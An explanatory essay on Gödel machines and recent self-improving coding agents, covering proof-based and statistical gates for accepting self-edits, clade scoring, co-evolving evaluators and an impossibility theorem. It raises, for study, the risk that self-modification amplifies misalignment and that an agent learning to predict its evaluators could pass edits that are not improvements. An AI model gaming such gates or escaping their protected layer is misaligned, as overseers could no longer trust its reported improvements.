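The theorems about expected-utility maximisers assume that an agent can already find the option it estimates to be best. A Gödel machine has to search for improvements, and may rewrite any part of its program once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presented the design as a general problem solver whose self-improvement is limited only by computation and proof. Proofs that a rewrite is worth making are very hard to find for real AI systems. Since 2025, several groups have built systems that keep the name but judge rewrites by testing them.

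### A program that searches for proofs about itself

The machine has a single life of T steps and cannot start again. It begins with a problem solver, which acts in the world and may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe:

- what each hardware instruction does to the machine's memory
- which inputs count as reward, and what each computation costs
- what the designers know about the environment, including probabilities
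- the initial program, including the proof searcher
- the utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

Describing the program inside itself isn't circular, since a program can print its own text.

The searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each builds a proof by adding axioms and applying rules of inference. A technique can also read part of the machine's memory and add what it finds as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output.

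Each technique w starts with a probability P(w), which determines its share of the search time. In round i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 therefore gets 128 steps in round 10. If a technique needs f steps to find a proof, the searcher needs roughly f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber calls this the optimal order of complexity, because the factor 1/P(w) stays the same however hard the problem is. But a technique of 100 binary instructions might have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes the factor about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will remove such slowdowns by rewriting its searcher.

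A technique can also write a candidate program, called switchprog, to carry out a rewrite. The machine runs it only after proving the target theorem:

u(run switchprog at time t₁) > u(keep running the present program at time t₁).

Here u is expected utility, and t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time. Switchprog can then change all the software, including the proof searcher.

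Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that a rewrite accepted in this way is better than waiting for the searcher to produce another. This holds because the value of continuing to run the present program includes the value of rewrites the searcher would find later. Suppose a rewrite would add 10 units of utility now, but the searcher would find one worth 50 units an hour later. If the delay loses little utility, continuing is worth more. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, so sound axioms cannot prove it, and the machine keeps searching instead of taking the first improvement it finds.

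The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. As with the registers, consistency is enough if a finite calculation could settle the comparison, but if the machine runs forever, the axioms may also need to be sound. "Optimal" here means only that the accepted rewrite beats what the present searcher would achieve, so a worse searcher sets a lower standard.

Utility covers the rest of the machine's life, so a proof that a rewrite is good also covers every later rewrite it leads to. Schmidhuber considers this one of the design's most important features. It also means the machine has to reason about successors whose choices it cannot predict.

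### The asteroid and the faster searcher

In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an asteroid that threatens 7 billion people. Suppose a machine finds a rewrite that would save 1,000 of them. If the machine compared the rewrite only with doing nothing, it would accept it, even if the rewrite ended all further search and another hour of searching would have saved everyone.

Schmidhuber's target theorem rules out this mistake but requires a harder proof. To accept the rewrite, the machine must prove that continuing to search would save fewer than 1,000 people on average. It might manage this if the asteroid were seconds away and no proof technique could finish in time. With a year left, it would have to prove an upper limit on how many people, on average, would be saved by a search it has not yet run. If it cannot, it does not accept the rewrite, and the 1,000 people may die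 while it searches.

A better rewrite would have the machine save the 1,000 people and then resume the old search. If the search went exactly as before, its results would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, so the machine would not have to evaluate them. But the rescue takes time, and the delayed search could find the plan for saving everyone too late to use it.

The Löbian obstacle matters when a rewrite changes the search itself. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the searcher twice as fast, because the change uses negligible resources over a long life. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good. The machine can prove that the faster searcher will not accept a rewrite until it has proved a target theorem, but the obstacle prevents the machine from concluding in general that the theorem will be true. If the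 axioms were inconsistent, a faster searcher might reach a disastrous rewrite sooner.

The obstacle does not affect a rewrite whose value does not depend on later proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the greatest reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly, but the machine starts with a general method that has a very long set-up phase. A short proof can show that pressing the lever immediately is better. Schmidhuber leaves the choice of axioms open, so designers could add a construction such as parametric polymorphism. The original design does not explain how the machine would come to trust its later proofs.

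Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore changes it cannot prove to be improvements. He adds that if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. The faster searcher is a counterexample, because people who already trust the axioms have good reason to install it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, found in a review that practical self-improving systems have given up Schmidhuber's guarantees and use statistical estimates instead. One of the best known is described by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It consists of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. The language model stays fixed, but an agent can change its own tools and ways of working. Each round has four steps:

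1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent studies records of its own performance on a benchmark, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. The resulting child attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, a larger set.
4. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

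After 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, which asks for changes to real software projects, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks tested, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had developed more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The gains carried over to another language model. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the best later agent solved 59.5 per cent.

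In one comparison, the original agent made all the edits, and progress soon slowed. This suggests that the later agents had become better at improving agents. In a second comparison, the system kept only its latest working version, and a bad edit made further improvement harder. The full system could return to an older agent, and two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

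The system admits an agent to the archive without testing what its descendants will do. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself, because changing its own program is a coding task. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could amplify misaligned behaviour over generations. Their agents ran in isolated environments under human monitoring and could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

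### Good scores and good descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that high-scoring agents have good descendants. For each agent in a completed search, they compared the estimate that had guided the search with the best score among the agent's descendants. For the Darwin machine, the correlation was 0.29 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. On the SWE-bench tasks, the estimate therefore accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in descendants' best scores. For SICA, another self-improving coding system, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.27.

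Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. They pool the results of every test the clade's members have taken. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. If agent A passes 30 and its two children pass 12 each, its clade scores 54 out of 180, or 30 per cent. If agent B passes 24 and its two children pass 33 and 36, its clade scores 93 out of 180, or about 52 per cent. The Darwin machine would tend to choose A as the next parent, while the Huxley machine would tend to choose B.

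The Huxley machine draws a plausible success rate for each clade based on that clade's record, then expands the clade with the highest draw. This means a clade with few results is still sometimes chosen. The machine also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, so an agent that keeps failing doesn't use up a full round of tests.

Clade scores predicted the best descendants much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. Wang and colleagues calculated these after excluding the test results most directly tied to the answer. Starting from an agent that solved 40 per cent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley machine reached 56.7 per cent and the Darwin machine 53.3, a difference of only two tasks. The Huxley machine used 517 hours of processor time and the Darwin machine 1,231. In a run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley machine raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent.

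Wang and colleagues also prove that a system which knew each clade's true value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their value is the expected quality of the best agent the clade will eventually produce, and their proof assumes that:

- only the final agent's performance matters
- tests can be repeated under the same conditions
- searching for proofs costs nothing
- every modification uses one unit of a fixed budget.

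These conditions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard. His machine earns or loses reward throughout its only life, so it could not compare its descendants by repeating an event such as an asteroid strike.

In practice, the system only has an estimate based on descendants that already exist. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade score is just its own score. Even a long record is weak evidence about later generations if they gain abilities their ancestors lacked.

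### When the evaluators also evolve

Some tasks have no benchmark. For example, no automatic test can establish whether a new scientific paper is good, although data exist on which papers human reviewers accepted. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) used such data to develop AI evaluators alongside the agents they judge.

The Red Queen machine works in periods called epochs. During an epoch, one fixed evaluator judges all the agents, while the search also produces new evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the current one only if it did better on those examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because old and new scores would reflect different standards. It keeps the agents and their work, which the new evaluator can judge when needed.

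The fixed examples limit how much worse the evaluators can get. If every evaluator's measured accuracy on those examples is within η of its true accuracy, a new evaluator can be at most 2η less accurate than the one it replaces. If η is 2 percentage points, the loss is at most 4 points. This bound does not cover qualities that the examples do not test.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the Red Queen machine's best coding agent solved 82.1 per cent of tasks that the search had not used. A version of the Huxley machine with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0 per cent, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 68.8 per cent in a basic agent at the same low reasoning effort. On Polyglot, the Red Queen machine had a smaller lead over the fixed-evaluator version, scoring 71.7 per cent against 69.9 per cent.

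The results for tasks without a benchmark are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of papers by the Red Queen machine's best writing agent, compared with 21.8 per cent for the version with a fixed evaluator. No human reviewers read the papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the machine itself. In Olympiad mathematics, the machine's best agent averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-designed system. This lead disappeared when the machine's own grader was excluded from the panel, with scores of 4.03 and 4.08 respectively.

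Changing the evaluator can also correct a bias. The fixed reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. When the Red Queen machine replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates, though it was less accurate overall than the more lenient one.

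### An error budget for an endless series of edits

Test scores depend partly on luck, so the more edits a system tries, the more likely it is that one will score well by chance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, simulated 2,000 runs in which a numerical program could change its settings 40 times. In one version, the program adopted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks. In 76.5 per cent of those runs, it adopted at least one change that was not a real improvement.

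Wu and colleagues proposed a gate that limits this risk over the whole series of edits. Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (July 2026) adapted it for agents that keep editing themselves with no fixed end. Both gates use sequential tests, which remain valid however often the system checks the results. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if the system checks repeatedly and stops as soon as the result looks good.

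One of Wu and colleagues' tests works like a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same randomly chosen tasks. A balance starts at $1, and a quarter of it is bet on the new version for each task. The balance grows by 25 per cent if only the new version succeeds, falls by 25 per cent if only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. The gate accepts the edit if the balance reaches $40. If the new version is no better, the balance does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. Reaching $40 takes 17 wins with no losses, or 23 wins with five losses.

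The gate also has to divide its allowance for error among all the edits it might ever test. For a total allowance δ, Wu and colleagues suggest spending

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

on the kth test. The first n allowances add up to δ × n/(n + 1), so the total never reaches δ, however many tests the system runs. Sengupta's version spends

αₖ = δ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 3.39 makes the endless series add up to δ. A constant of 2, which might seem a natural choice, would overspend the budget by 69 per cent.

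With δ set at 5 per cent, the budgets start as follows. The last column shows how many tasks are enough for a 90 per cent chance of accepting a new version that succeeds 5 percentage points more often. These figures come from a formula by Wu and colleagues for a simpler test with a fixed number of tasks.

| Test number | Allowance in Wu and colleagues' budget | Allowance in Sengupta's budget | Tasks needed with Wu and colleagues' budget |
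|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3.1% | about 9,500 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 0.61% | about 11,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 0.026% | about 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.00050% | 0.00069% | about 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000050% | 0.000031% | about 25,200 |

The hundredth test needs only about twice as many tasks as the first, although its allowance is about 5,000 times smaller. The size of the improvement affects the number of tasks much more. The first test would need about 236,000 tasks to detect a gain of 1 percentage point instead of 5. More efficient tests could reduce these figures, but 60 benchmark tasks would still be far too few to confirm a small gain.

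The chance that the gate ever accepts an edit that is not an improvement is at most the sum of the separate allowances, which is at most δ. The tests need not be independent, but each must remain valid given everything the system has already seen. The system must therefore choose an edit before collecting the evidence for the final decision.

The gate must remain outside the agent's control. Wu and colleagues require a protected layer that contains the test, the data and the record of spending, much like a fixed verifier. They also distinguish a trained model from the procedure that trained it. Showing that one model is better does not show that the same procedure will produce better models in future. So a successor can pass the gate even if it is bad at building its own successors, although each of those would also have to pass.

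An edit can also change the situation in which the agent works. If a coding agent becomes faster, for example, its users may start giving it harder jobs. Sengupta's gate tries to allow for this by accepting an edit only if

lower bound on the gain − ε × W ≥ −tolerance.

W measures how much the two versions' rewards differ, and ε estimates how strongly the agent's changes alter its future tasks. Suppose the lower bound on the gain is 0.04, W is 0.06 and the tolerance is 0. If ε is set to 0.5, the left side is 0.01 and the gate accepts the edit. If the true value is 1, the left side should have been −0.02 and the gate should have rejected the edit.

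The correction therefore needs a reliable limit on ε, and Sengupta leaves open whether the error guarantee holds when edits change the agent's future tasks and the agent chooses which edits to propose. The tolerance also allows small losses to add up. With a tolerance of 0.01 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, fifty accepted edits could lower the expected reward by up to 0.5 without any of them counting as an error under the gate's rule. Sengupta left this gate out of the live benchmark runs because it took too long, so the improvements in those runs are not evidence that it works.

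### Why no gate can recognise every improvement

Statistical gates accept some bad edits and miss some good ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no computer program can avoid both mistakes for all possible agents. Suppose a gate V always finishes and decides whether to replace program p with program q. To keep the example simple, give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 when its input is 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. Let p output 0, so that its score is 0. Now let q do the following:

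1. Run V to find out whether it would accept q as a replacement for p.
2. If V accepts q, output 0.
3. If V rejects q, output 1.

If V accepts q, it accepts a program that is no better than p, and if it rejects q, it rejects an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program like q, which refers to its own code, exists. The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that one achievable score is higher than another.

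Asking only for one improvement from a list of proposals does not help. The list can contain a program that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise, while every other proposal is a copy of p. Letting the gate toss coins does not help either. If such a gate were right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs, another program could try every sequence of tosses and follow the majority, which would give a perfect gate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

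A gate can easily avoid accepting bad edits by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A Gödel machine with sound axioms accepts only real improvements, so it has to miss some. For the simple score above, it misses infinitely many, because a program can list everything the machine can prove, but no program can list all the true improvements.

The main practical risk implied by the theorem is that an agent that learns to predict its evaluators could propose edits that pass the gate without being good.

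Limits on time and on the number of proposals make a reliable gate possible. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals. The gate can run each proposal for T steps and pick one that scores higher. The program q is no longer a problem, because it has to run the whole gate first and cannot finish within T steps.

This guarantee applies only to the time-limited score, which can rise while the true score falls. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but takes too long on all of them, so its time-limited score is 0. An update makes it fast on one task and wrong on another. After five such updates, it solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so its time-limited score has risen from 0 to 5 while its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. Each update correctly passed the gate because it raised the time-limited score.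 An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

### How developers approve changes in practice

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems in which an agent modifies its harness, the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. A common worry is that an edit made to fix failures will make the agent worse at tasks it used to do well. HarnessX therefore checks whether the agent still solves its earlier tasks. Self-Harness accepts an edit only if overall performance improves on at least one of two task sets and falls on neither. MOSS, which modifies agents already in use, tests each edit on failures that occurred during that use and asks the user for approval before installing it. It can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks.

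Cai and colleagues work out when an edit of this kind is safe to adopt. Let Z be the proportion of work on which the present agent fails, L the edit's contribution to average reward from those failures, and D the average size of the change in reward, up or down, on the rest of the work. Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

For example, if the agent fails 30 per cent of the time, with L = 0.06 and D = 0.05, the edit gains at least 0.06 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.025. Cai and colleagues prove that if each edit passes a test of this condition, the guaranteed gains add up over many edits with high probability, even though each new agent helps generate the next edits. If users' tasks change, the guarantee shrinks by an amount that depends on how much they change in total.

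Their test also stops approving edits once an agent becomes good enough. Suppose an agent has an average reward of 0.96, fails 4 per cent of the time, and may adopt edits with a D of up to 0.05. The test allows for a loss of 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048 on work the agent already does well, but no edit can gain more than the remaining 0.04, so the test rejects every edit, even those that would help. The agent can keep improving if the test uses measured losses instead of assuming the largest permitted ones.

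Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which a first edit improves an agent but leaves it unable to ever produce another acceptable edit. Judging the agent by its present performance would miss this, as with the Huxley machine's clades.

The impossibility theorem covers only automatic gates, so it does not apply to approval by a user, as in MOSS. But the user may have little evidence beyond the same test results. Restoring the old version helps only if the health checks detect the fault. Even then, as Wu and colleagues point out, it may not recover the resources the agent has already used.
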